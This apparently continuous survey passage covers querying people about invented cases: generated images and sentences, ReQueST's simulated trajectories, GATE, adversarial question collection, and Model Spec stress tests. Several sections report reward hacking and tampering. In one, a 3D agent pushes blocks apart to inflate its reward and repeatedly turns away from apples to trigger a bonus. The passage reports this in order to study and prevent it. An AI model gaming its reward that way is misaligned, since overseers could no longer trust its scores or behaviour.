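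In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert nearly repeated Lang and Baum's experiment with better pictures. Their generator produced rows of images in which, for example, a 0 gradually turned into an 8, and people marked where the change happened. Ten people marked the same ten rows for each of three sets of images. Their marks were about one image away from the average mark for digits from photographs of house numbers, four for handwritten digits, and nine for shoes that turned into handbags. In half of the shoe-to-handbag rows, people saw no change.

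To see how much such disagreement mattered, Huijser and van Gemert had a computer mark the rows and added random errors. The classifier learned more from marked changes than from labels on single images until the errors reached about four images, for both sets of digits. So people were probably accurate enough on house numbers, borderline on handwritten digits and too inconsistent on shoes. When a person marked the rows, only ten per set, marking the change worked slightly better on handwritten digits, and the other differences could have been chance.

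Natural-looking images seem to remove much, but not all, of the trouble that Lang and Baum ran into. People agreed most on rows with clear images and a sudden change. When one thing gradually changes into another, better images don't help people decide where the first ends and the second begins.

### Generated sentences

Schumann and Rehbein showed that Lewis and Gale's prediction no longer held, at least for very short texts. They trained a model to turn a sentence into 50 numbers and any 50 numbers into a sentence. Their program started from "good movie" and "bad movie" and halved the line between positive and negative examples, much as Baum's algorithm does. It then chose more points near the boundary and turned them into sentences.

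They compared two ways of choosing the points with four ways of picking real sentences from a pool of 1.2 million. Schumann labelled 500 sentences per method in each of three runs, without knowing which method had supplied each sentence.

| Source of the sentences | Skipped as neutral or garbled | Median seconds per sentence | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, at points in random directions | 28.1% | 1.4 | 4 |
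| Invented, at points along a path | 20.9% | 1.9 | 5 |
| Real, nearest to points in random directions | 34.2% | 4.1 | 9 |
| Real, nearest to points along a path | 35.8% | 4.1 | 10 |
| Real, where the classifier was least certain | 39.0% | 4.2 | 10 |
| Real, chosen at random | 36.8% | 4.1 | 9 |

The real sentences nearest to the chosen points gave the best classifier for a given number of labels, but the invented sentences gave a clearly better one for a given amount of labeling time. At the median speeds, labeling 500 of the quickest kind of invented sentence takes about 12 minutes, while labeling 500 random real sentences takes about 34.

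Much of that saving probably came from the sentences being short. Invention may have mattered less, because 59% of the sentences Schumann labelled from the quickest method already existed in the pool. A program that selected short real sentences might have saved as much time, but Schumann and Rehbein didn't try one.

A person skipped fewer of these sentences even though the program had aimed for its own boundary. A sentence like "a complete mess" is a close call only for a classifier that has seen very little. Early in training, the cases that confuse a program may be clear to its overseer, so asking about them needn't produce unreliable verdicts. As the program improves and its boundary approaches the overseer's, the questions most useful to it should become harder for the overseer to answer.

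When Schumann and Rehbein converted the generated sentences back into numbers, they also found that the sentences landed some distance from the points the program had chosen. Making a case readable can change the question put to the overseer. Some methods accept this deliberately, such as ReQueST, which penalises unrealistic scenes when it trains agents on imagined behaviour. An overseer's verdict applies to the case they read, and Schumann and Rehbein got better results when they trained the classifier on the points where the sentences had landed.

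Every sentence in their test was labelled either positive or negative, so the scores don't measure how the classifier would handle the many real sentences that are neither.

Invented text may be most useful when relevant real text is hard to find. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) argues this for tweets on a particular subject, because searching all of Twitter for good examples is impractical. Language models have since made fluent text easy to produce, and GATE, for example, uses them to put questions and sample cases to people.

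A language model can also restrict what a program learns. In *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026), a language model proposes candidate rules and the program chooses queries to decide between them, so the program can learn only rules that the model proposes. If the model never proposes a rule that treats payroll files differently, the program won't choose queries to test for one.

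People can make some judgements about invented cases as easily as about real ones. English speakers can tell that "blick" could be a word and "bnick" could not, though neither exists. *Learning Phonotactics from Linguistic Informants* (2024) describes a program that learns a language's sound patterns by asking a speaker whether word forms are acceptable. On some problems it needed fewer answers when it chose the forms carefully than when it chose them at random. Overseers who hold a clear general rule, such as never deleting the only copy of a contract, can probably apply it as easily to an invented file as to a real one, but they have no such rule for the audit.

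### When an experiment supplies the answer

Invented queries have worked well when nobody has to judge them. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes the yeast robot that Settles admired. The robot worked with strains that each lacked a gene and tried to find out what the missing genes did. Its program kept a list of hypotheses, worked out their predictions for every possible experiment, and chose the experiment that would lead to an answer at the lowest expected cost. The robot then grew the yeast, and the program discarded the hypotheses whose predictions were wrong. Always choosing the cheapest experiment cost three times as much as the program's method, and the program's choices were about as good as people's.

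A later robot, Adam, also generated its own hypotheses about yeast genes. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) report in *The automation of science* that they confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments.

A simulation can sometimes supply the labels, as the yeast did. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023) notes that experts struggle to label poor synthetic scans, and describes a study that used a physics simulation instead to label generated heart-valve images. This method was up to ten times as efficient as generating images at random, but its labels are only as accurate as the simulation.

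A developer can do something similar with an agent by building the invented situation in a test environment and letting the agent act. The company could put a lone contract among the old drafts on a copy of its drive, then check whether the agent deletes it and whether anyone can recover it. The test would settle both questions. In the audit case, a test could show whether the agent obeys the finance director, but a person would still have to decide whether it should.

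## Training agents on a person's verdicts about imagined behaviour

Testing an agent in an invented situation is easy if someone can build a copy of its environment. A company can copy its shared drive, but nobody has an exact copy of a city's roads or a customer's kitchen, and a mistake in the real place may injure someone. Since the late 2010s, researchers working on cars and robots have tried training a simulator on recordings and using it to generate examples of what an agent might do. A person then judges the examples.

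### Waiting for the accident

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much of a numerical score, called reward, as it can. Considerate driving, unlike a game, has no built-in score, so developers train a reward model on overseers' verdicts. Often the overseer watches two short clips and picks the better one. The reward model predicts a score for every step, and the scores for each clip are added to give totals R₁ and R₂. The usual formula puts the chance that the overseer prefers the first clip at e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂), so if R₁ is two points higher than R₂, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the overseer's choices.

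The clips usually show what the agent has just done, so they are encountered situations. This keeps the questions relevant, but the overseer can't reject a crash until it has happened. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a programmed score to train a standard agent to collect apples on a platform without walls. Even in the best case, the agent fell off more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. Researchers call the problem of learning without such accidents safe exploration.

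### How ReQueST invents a query

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed asking people about simulated accidents instead. They called their method ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of situations and actions.

The program first records what happens when an agent acts at random, and learns from the recordings how likely any trajectory is. This likelihood, p(τ), is the probability of the starting situation multiplied by the probability of each later situation given the previous situation and action. If the situations are pictures, the program compresses each one into a short list of numbers and works with those.

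It then searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J is the acquisition function, or usefulness score. The second term penalises implausible trajectories, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With natural logarithms, each tenfold drop in likelihood lowers the total score by 2.3λ. If λ is zero, the program can invent whatever trajectory has the highest J. As λ rises, its trajectories must resemble the recordings more closely.

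The overseer labels each step of the winning trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and each label has a fixed reward. In one task, good was worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10, so a step the networks rated 80% likely to be neutral and 20% likely to be unsafe scored −2. The program retrains the networks on the new labels and searches again. The overseer decides when the reward model is good enough, but can judge it only by the queries the program has picked.

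The agent acts in the real environment only after this. It simulates many possible sequences of actions, starts the one with the highest predicted reward, and soon plans again.

### Four reasons to ask

The ideal acquisition function would measure how much the agent would improve once the reward model learned from the answer. Nobody can compute that for a realistic task, so ReQueST uses four substitutes, each of which produces its own queries.

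Queries chosen to maximise uncertainty show the behaviour on which the four networks disagree most. In the driving task, they showed a car rolling to the edge of the road and slowing down.

Maximising predicted reward is meant to catch reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score for behaviour nobody wanted. For example, a reward model for the file agent might give its highest score to deleting everything to free up space. An overseer who saw that imagined run could correct the score before the agent acted on it.

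Minimising predicted reward produces the behaviour that the reward model scores lowest, such as a car driving off the road as fast as possible. Records from a careful agent contain few such examples, so a reward model trained on them may not identify unsafe behaviour accurately.

Maximising novelty means searching for trajectories unlike any the overseer has already labelled. It is most useful early on, when the networks may all agree simply because they have seen the same few examples.

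Reddy and colleagues removed each query-generating function in turn. Performance on the driving task fell most without the reward-minimising queries, while performance on the navigation task fell only without the uncertainty queries. With handwritten digits, the novelty queries helped at first but were later wasted on images that looked much alike.

### Digits, a trap and a racing car

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks and compared it with two programs whose queries were limited to what happened in the training environment. One acted at random, and the other chose actions to maximise its current reward model's score.

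In the digit task, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test contained only 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better because it could invent images of the missing digits. It could do so because Reddy and colleagues had trained its image generator on all ten digits, so the result is not evidence that a program can invent a kind of case missing from all its data.

The navigation task was a square map with a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right corner and had to go round the trap to reach the goal. ReQueST's reward model identified all the unsafe positions without the agent ever entering one. The other programs' reward models identified none, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

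These striking figures follow largely from the design of the task. Reddy and colleagues placed the trap where an agent in training would rarely go, then let ReQueST query any point on the map. A program can't learn about a trap it never encounters and can't query. The task still shows how the method catches a bad extrapolation. The first demonstrations led up and to the right, towards the goal, so the reward model gave high scores to positions beyond it, in the far corner. ReQueST queried that corner, and the label "neutral" corrected the mistake.

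The car racing experiment is better evidence, because training and testing started from the same situations. ReQueST still did better than the other programs, mainly because they were trained on verdicts about a narrow range of driving in which the car rarely left the road.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the digit and navigation reward models in their training environments. There, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used verdicts on real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. Asking about invented behaviour therefore seems to help when the agent will face situations missing from its experience, or when its experience contains too few failures. Otherwise, asking about real behaviour works at least as well.

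### How realistic should a query be?

Reddy and colleagues varied λ to find out how far a query should depart from reality. At the realistic extreme (λ = ∞), the program could choose only the actions, and its simulator generated everything that followed.

| Task | Difference between training and test | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Entirely different digits | An intermediate λ |
| Navigation | Start next to the trap instead of far from it | λ = 0 |
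| Car racing | None | λ = ∞ |

The digit result shows a trade-off, since images did worse when they were too conventional or too free. The navigation result is much weaker evidence of one, because Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes. They also designed the task as a check, in which having no realism requirement should work best and full realism should fail.

That task also shows that an unrealistic query needn't be confusing. ReQueST's queries moved the agent from its starting point to anywhere on the map in one impossible step. But a person could still tell whether that point was inside the trap by looking at the map, because the answer didn't depend on how the agent got there.

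In car racing, freely invented images were incomprehensible even when λ was high. Reddy and colleagues had to start each query from a real recorded scene and restrict how the scene could change. The best racing queries therefore combined an encountered scene with invented actions and simulated consequences.

Programs simulating users gave all the verdicts on these queries. For digits, the program compared each image with the full labelled collection and chose the label of the closest matches, so it would label even a smudge. The sweep over λ therefore measures how useful a program's labels are for training at each level of realism, without testing whether people can understand the queries. People had failed badly at labelling hybrid digits in the 1990s, so the best setting for digits might well be more realistic with human overseers.

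### Contractors in a three-dimensional world

Rahtz and colleagues repeated the approach with people. Their agent saw a simple 3D world in first person and had to reach three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a switch. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge. In another, its reward depended on the distance between two blocks, and it could tamper with that reward by bumping into the blocks and moving them.

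Twenty contractors, told to avoid the dangers, spent 160 hours exploring the worlds, and a program learned to simulate the worlds from their recordings. Judging took about 10 hours. A contractor watched imagined clips and drew a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions. For another 200, the program searched for the behaviour that its reward model scored highest or lowest.

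On the platform, this training involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and those falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. The agent trained this way collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three after hundreds of falls. Only the agents trained on imagined behaviour could do the task in the world with the blocks, where the standard agent pushed the blocks apart to give itself a permanently high reward and collected hardly any apples.

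This is good evidence that people can give useful verdicts on imagined behaviour. It is weaker evidence on whether a program should search for special queries, because the comparison with standard reinforcement learning doesn't separate the effect of the 200 optimised clips from that of the 500 random ones. The agent's performance also stopped improving after about 250 clips.

The contractors often had trouble seeing what was going on. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues blame the blurry video for some of the inconsistency in the curves. They told contractors to draw a zero if they couldn't tell what was happening, which was also the score for a clear view with no apples in it. If the picture became unclear just as the agent reached the edge, the reward model would therefore have learned that the scene was harmless.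 An option to skip the clip would have avoided this.

Another failure came from a part of the reward that nobody had judged. Rahtz and colleagues had added a programmed bonus for any sudden drop in a high predicted score, which usually meant the agent had eaten an apple. The agent learned to walk up to an apple, turn sharply away to trigger the bonus, then look back and repeat. The search for high-scoring behaviour used the reward model without the bonus, so it couldn't be relied on to reveal the problem.

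The method also needs people to recognise danger, or at least situations close to it. Contractors could see the agent approaching an edge, but better images wouldn't help in some other cases. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise.

### Choosing questions people can answer

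Even when the clips are perfectly clear, a program may ask a person to choose between two that are too similar to tell apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast its user wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference.

If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a robot could learn whether someone's ideal is above or below 5 by asking them to choose between 2 and 8. Most people could make that choice. So a program can sometimes locate a boundary without showing anyone a boundary case.

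Volume removal, a popular method at the time, couldn't distinguish between these questions. It chooses the pair of clips that maximises the average of 1 − (P₁² + P₂²), where P₁ and P₂ are the chances that a person with given preferences picks each clip. The highest possible value is one half, when both chances are 50%. Two copies of the same clip always reach this value, so a question that teaches the robot nothing scores at least as high as any other.

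Bıyık and colleagues instead used information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have when giving it. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to both answers, so its uncertainty is one bit. If the person would also be guessing, the question yields no information. If the person would give the answer that fits their preferences 90% of the time, their uncertainty is about half a bit, so the question yields the other half. The robot can also subtract a penalty for the person's time from this gain, and stop asking when the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question.

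Fifteen people tried both methods in simulated tasks, and 12 tried them with a real robot. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two tasks where they compared the final results, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

More recent work also favours clear comparisons. *SENIOR* (2025) picks clips in which the agent moves in visibly different ways. *DAPPER* (2025) reports that people couldn't distinguish about 60% of the most similar pairs. When they did state a preference, it was right more than 80% of the time even for similar pairs, and always right once the difference was large enough. This supports giving people a "can't tell" button. The field still has little evidence from ordinary overseers. In *CLARIFY* (2025), for example, which proposes another way to handle ambiguous comparisons, the human labellers were the researchers themselves.

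These methods define an easy question rather narrowly. Bıyık and colleagues assume that people hesitate when two options are almost equally good. If a reward model gave two incomprehensible clips very different scores, the choice would count as easy under their formula. A program that invents queries for people probably needs both ReQueST's penalty on unlikely trajectories, which roughly helps keep clips comprehensible, and information gain, which helps avoid close calls.

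### A person at the wheel

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) kept the learned simulator but had people compare imagined clips instead of labelling single steps. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) dropped the automated search for queries. In its method, DROPJ, a person drives a car inside the learned simulator for about five minutes and sometimes leaves the road on purpose. A program cuts the drive into short clips and pairs them at random. An overseer says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better.

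Kazantzidis and colleagues tested whether a person invents worse clips than a program by comparing ReQueST with a version of their own method that used the same kind of label. The person's clips were more varied, and the agent trained on them drove somewhat better, although the difference could have been chance (p = 0.06). That agent spent no less time on the grass than ReQueST's. ReQueST needed more than three minutes to compute each clip, and its best agent required about four hours of waiting. If five minutes of deliberate driving works at least as well, the search isn't worth the wait, at least in a game that a person can easily play. It might still be worthwhile where people can't act out the failures themselves.

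Two people also judged the same 600 pairs, which gives a rare direct measure of whether overseers agree about imagined behaviour. Both skipped 172 pairs, some because the simulator had produced visual nonsense and some because the choice was unclear. One of them skipped another 38. When both answered, they disagreed on only 6 of the 293 pairs that involved unsafe driving, but on 22 of the 97 pairs in which both clips were safe.

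So these two overseers were reliable about accidents and less so about driving style. The agreement rates cover only pairs that both people found clear enough to answer, but skipping a bad query does little harm besides wasting time. When Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the answers, their agent still performed well with 60% of the answers about safe driving wrong, but failed with 15% of the answers about unsafe driving wrong. The two overseers disagreed about unsafe driving only 2% of the time, well below that level.

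### When the simulator is wrong

A sound verdict on an imagined trajectory may still be useless if the trajectory couldn't happen. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze agent whose simulator lets it pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. An overseer asked to pick the better run may well choose the shorter one, which would reward the agent for exploiting an error in its simulator.

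Developers would ask which of two simulated runs is more realistic and use the answers to repair the simulator. In one set of mazes, 1,600 such answers raised the share of correct predictions from 88% to 97% when the program concentrated on places where its simulator was uncertain. The answers came from a program that knew the true rules, so the result doesn't show that people could do as well. Verdicts are also an inefficient way to teach a simulator from nothing. It took about a million comparisons to match what 1,000 recorded steps could teach, so real records are a much more efficient source when a developer can get them safely.

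A single repair may not last, because the agent changes as it learns. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the updated agent reaches. One recent system therefore feeds the agent's new behaviour back into the simulator's training. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with the reward model. Queries that improved the reward model overall often did little for the agent, because they concerned behaviour the agent would not choose. Learning was more efficient when queries stayed close to the agent's current behaviour, which supports asking about either real runs or imagined runs by the latest version of the agent.

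Some newer systems replace the person with an AI judge. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes training robots in a video simulator, with an AI model judging whether each imagined attempt succeeded. The model's instructions include a warning that the video may contain errors.

Google DeepMind has compared people's verdicts on imagined behaviour with real results, though to test robots rather than train them. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), people watched eight-second generated videos of a two-armed robot and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then ran the same tasks on real robots, carrying out more than 1,600 trials across all their experiments. The verdicts on the videos accurately predicted how eight versions of the robot's control program would rank, but underestimated their success rates.

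The rankings also held up fairly well when the researchers edited new objects and backgrounds into the scenes. In one invented scene, the robot was supposed to pick up a pink brush but reached for a more familiar banana. Other scenes revealed unsafe behaviour, some of which the researchers reproduced with real props. A developer could reasonably use such videos to choose between two versions of a robot, but would need real trials to find out how often the better one fails.

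## Language models that write the cases people judge

Language models seldom write incoherent text, though generated video is still sometimes incoherent. The old warning that people may find synthesised queries incomprehensible, which *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) repeats, no longer applies to what a language model writes.

The remaining worry is that the case may be unrelated to the system's work. A model asked to write a difficult request to the file agent might describe a departing scientist who wants the agent to destroy the only evidence of a falsified drug trial. That case is easy to understand, but the requests in the log may look more like "clear out q3 pls", where the hard part is working out which folder the employee means. A verdict about the scientist doesn't help with that.

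### Fluent cases and relevant ones

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) measures this gap in systems that look up documents to answer questions, comparing generated questions with real ones from a survey. The generated questions were long and covered the whole collection of documents, whereas the real ones were often a single phrase and repeatedly concerned the same few pages. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the generated ones. Nearly half of the real questions needed live information or a refusal. The generated questions tested neither, because the generator had written each one from a document that contained the answer.

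Generated questions can lead a developer to build the wrong thing. In a system described in *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), over 90% of searches appeared to need extra help from a language model when tested with generated questions, compared with 27.8% for real users' questions. The real questions averaged seven words and often matched the wording of the right article, while the generated ones were longer and used a richer vocabulary.

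Language models seem to imitate users poorly. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 language-model simulations of people asking for help with coding and writing. The simulated users differed greatly from real ones, leaving out some common behaviours and adding others that real users didn't show. The study didn't involve overseers' verdicts, and a developer could probably narrow the gap by showing the model some real requests.

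### Five minutes with GPT-4

The best-known test of language models as questioners is GATE, short for generative active task elicitation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) recruited 388 people for three tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had to predict which online articles a person would want to read, when they would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of characters they would accept as email addresses. Each participant spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences and then judged a set of test cases. GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what the participant had said.

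GPT-4 also asked the questions, in one of three styles. Some participants judged examples GPT-4 had invented, such as an article about yoga and mental health. Others answered yes-or-no questions about their general views, such as whether they enjoyed reading about health and wellness. The rest answered open-ended questions, such as what hobbies they had and why they liked them.

Only the invented examples count as queries here, because the other questions don't ask the person to judge a case. An open-ended question for the file agent's overseer might be "What should the agent check before it deletes anything?" This is a sensible question, but the answer would be a general rule rather than a judgment about a particular case.

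For comparison, one group in each task wrote a description of their preferences. In the article task, two more groups judged real items from a collection of 160,000 news articles. One group saw random articles. For the other, a program sorted the articles into 15 clusters by topic and wording and drew from each in turn, a form of pool-based querying that aims for variety. Li and colleagues made this comparison only for articles because they had no ready-made pool of bread thefts or email addresses.

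If GPT-4 gave an 80% chance that someone would say yes, it scored 0.8 when they did and 0.2 when they didn't. Li and colleagues measured each minute how far the average score had risen above its level before any questions, so methods that learned quickly did better. Each group had 19 to 31 people.

| Task | Source of the test cases | Significant gains over asking nothing | Significant gains over other methods |
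|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | Real newspaper and magazine articles | All three question styles | GATE over both groups that judged real articles, especially with open-ended questions |
| Stealing bread | Written by the researchers | All three question styles | None |
| Email addresses | Written by the researchers | Invented examples only | GATE over people's own descriptions |

GATE beat a pool, but the strongest result came from questions without an invented case. One plausible reason is that a single answer about someone's hobbies helps GPT-4 predict their responses to hundreds of articles, while a "no" to the yoga article could mean that the person dislikes yoga, health news or long analyses.

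The comparison also slightly favored invented cases over the pool of real articles. GPT-4 could base each question on the earlier answers, while the program that took articles from each cluster in turn ignored them. Li and colleagues found, using simulated participants, that choosing the articles whose answers were most uncertain made little difference. But they didn't let GPT-4 read the conversation and then pick a real article to ask about, which would have separated the benefit of inventing cases from the benefit of choosing questions well. On a second measure, which ignored how well GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy, the gains were smaller and noisier, particularly for open-ended questions.

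### A rule that left out universities

Invented examples looked better for email addresses, where they were the only style of question that significantly beat asking nothing. With about 20 people per group, this is weak evidence that they beat the other styles, but there is good reason to expect it because people are bad at stating rules of this kind. Participants' written descriptions lowered GPT-4's average score slightly, though this may have been noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, and later accepted "user@domain.edu".

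That person had probably not thought of universities. The concrete case brought up an exception that the stated rule had missed. The same could happen with an overseer who says the file agent must never delete a contract, then approves deleting a duplicate. People also seem not to notice such gaps until they see cases. Participants who described their taste in articles rated how well their description covered it at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but at 3.9 after seeing the test articles. When participants described their views on stealing bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

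A company could therefore ask its overseers for a rule, then use invented cases to look for exceptions. When an overseer's verdict on a case conflicts with the rule, the company should ask the overseer which to keep, since the verdict could be the mistake.

### Invented questions, invented tests

GATE offers less evidence on whether verdicts on invented cases carry over to real ones. In the email task, GPT-4 made up odd addresses such as "user.name@123-example.com", and Li and colleagues wrote the test addresses themselves, as they did the test cases for bread. Success on these tests means that verdicts on some invented cases help to predict verdicts on others. It doesn't show how the resulting filter would handle what people type into a sign-up form, which is presumably many ordinary addresses and some typing errors.

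Only the article task used natural test cases, and those were popular articles the researchers had collected rather than what participants would have come across in a normal week. It was also the task in which open-ended questions did best.

The study is more encouraging about whether people can judge invented cases. Participants generally found it less demanding to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions than to write a description. They could also reply in their own words. Asked about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family, one participant said this would probably be fine but that stealing to get back at the corporation would not, a distinction that a bare "yes" would have lost. But Li and colleagues didn't check whether people would give the same verdicts a week later, and people can give unreliable answers even to easy questions.

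Later work has added less evidence from people than one might expect. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains a model to ask better questions, but language models played all the users in its tests. The paper acknowledges that eliciting preferences from real people could be slightly different. Li and colleagues had already tried simulated participants, who ranked the methods much as people did when the topic was articles or email addresses, but not when it was the moral question of stealing bread. If that pattern is general, simulated users are least trustworthy on moral questions, which are most like the audit.

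*Beyond expert users* (2026) did study people, who imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as the collar and the neckline. Anyone who was unsure could ask to see examples or read a short explanation. If they then typed a preference, the researchers took this as evidence that they had formed one. Participants could also say "I don't care", but someone who has just looked at several collars can easily name one without minding much which they get. If an overseer starts with no settled view on an unfamiliar case and forms one after seeing examples, it would be safer to check that the view stays the same after a few more.

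### A diet of hard cases

Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "a potential edge case" that would reveal as much as possible. Training a system mostly on such cases may have a drawback. In the best experiment on this, people, not a language model, invented the cases.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and mark the answers. They randomly assigned workers either to write questions that a language model would answer incorrectly, with the model answering as they worked, or to write questions about the same passages without a model. Workers in the first group earned 75 cents for five questions plus 15 cents for each one the model got wrong. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

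Training on the trick questions generally helped models answer other trick questions. In one comparison, it raised the share of exactly correct answers from 12.8% to 21.9%. But it usually hurt performance on other kinds of questions. BERT, one of the models in the study, did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside collections when trained on ordinary questions instead, and by more than ten percentage points on six of them. On a set of biomedical questions, BERT answered 35.1% exactly right after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it.

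The bonus changed what people asked. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of the same number of successful trick questions. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and names, so workers who wanted the bonus learned to avoid them. Models usually learned more from a random sample of everything these workers wrote, including their failed attempts, than from the successes alone.

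Random assignment makes this strong evidence that seeking out a model's failures can distort a training set. People made up the ordinary questions too, so this isn't a clean comparison of invented and encountered cases. Adding the original training data reduced the damage on some collections, so trick questions may do little harm as a supplement.

The harm may also fade if people keep looking for examples that fool the model for long enough. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of a similar exercise, in which workers wrote statements and labelled whether they followed from a passage. After four rounds, training on ordinary statements gave the best results. By the end, a model trained on statements written to fool a constantly updated target model made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary statements. As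 the target model improved, workers had to find new ways to fool it, which made their examples more varied.

Wallace and colleagues used only ten passages, and experts wrote the test statements, so their result doesn't show that the benefit would extend to encountered cases. Other workers checked every statement and accepted somewhat fewer as usable when they were aimed at the updated model (63%) than when they were ordinary ones (about 70%).

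Kaushik and colleagues suggest having workers edit an existing question until the model fails. That would be a local query, and starting from existing questions would help keep the mix of topics normal. Language models can now do the editing. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) describes a system in which people label model-written variants of real examples that change some features and keep others fixed. The edits need checking, because a model may change the wording without changing the correct label. *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (2024) checks edits with a three-step automatic filter, and reports that the original label no longer applied after a high share of them.

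### Dilemmas that test the rules

Invented cases are easier to justify when they test a written rule. AI companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. If two principles in the Model Spec give opposite instructions about the same request, the document has a fault, even if the request is rare.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They began with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write a request for each pair that forced a choice between the two values. The models also wrote versions in which the user strongly favored one of the values. In one example, someone due to address their board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud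 will halve IT costs, with no caveats. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models answered the requests, and another model graded each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. Zhang and colleagues kept the requests whose grades varied most. This is query-by-committee applied to a pool that language models wrote, with disagreement among the answers as the acquisition function.

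Three AI judges then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with the Model Spec. By majority vote, the judges found fault with all five answers to 9.7% of the requests on which the five models had disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they had disagreed least. Sometimes the Spec's principles conflicted, as when a request had both risky and legitimate uses, so that helping could break a safety rule and refusing could break the instruction to assume good intentions.

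The judges often disagreed, however. Pairs of them reached the same verdict about 70% of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one judge's objection was enough to fault an answer, the 9.7% rose to 49.4%. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge saw no false statements in the answer, while another thought that omitting those topics was itself inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and concluded that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the document, not from carelessness. The company can therefore use the disagreements to find wording it should clarify, but the rates depend too much on the judges to measure how faulty the document is.

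The rates also don't measure how often users run into these faults. The values came from real conversations, but they were paired at random, and the models that wrote the requests refused to write many of the most dangerous ones. A company would still need its logs to decide which contradictions to fix first.

*EDGEGEN* (2026) gives a reason to generate cases from rules even when a company has other examples. It compares ten training cases that people put together for a customer-service agent with ten generated ones. The human set consisted mostly of requests the agent should approve, while half of the generated set tested when to refuse or verify. In one generated case, a traveller falsely claims that her flight has already left or been badly disrupted. Twenty cases are very few, but the pattern is believable, because people write rules about false claims when they expect them, and a collection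 of typical requests may not include any.

People's views matter most where a rule is ambiguous, and researchers can use models to simulate those views as well as to write the cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) has GPT-5 write cases that obey one policy and break another, then has a smaller model judge them in the roles of different stakeholders. Telling the model to play a role produced too narrow a range of verdicts, so the researchers first had it generate reflections for each role. The resulting range may resemble that of real people, but it depends partly on how the researchers worded the instructions.

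### A thousand people and a set of invented chats

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four replies to each of up to 20 synthetic prompts. A model ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some of the Spec's rules as a result.

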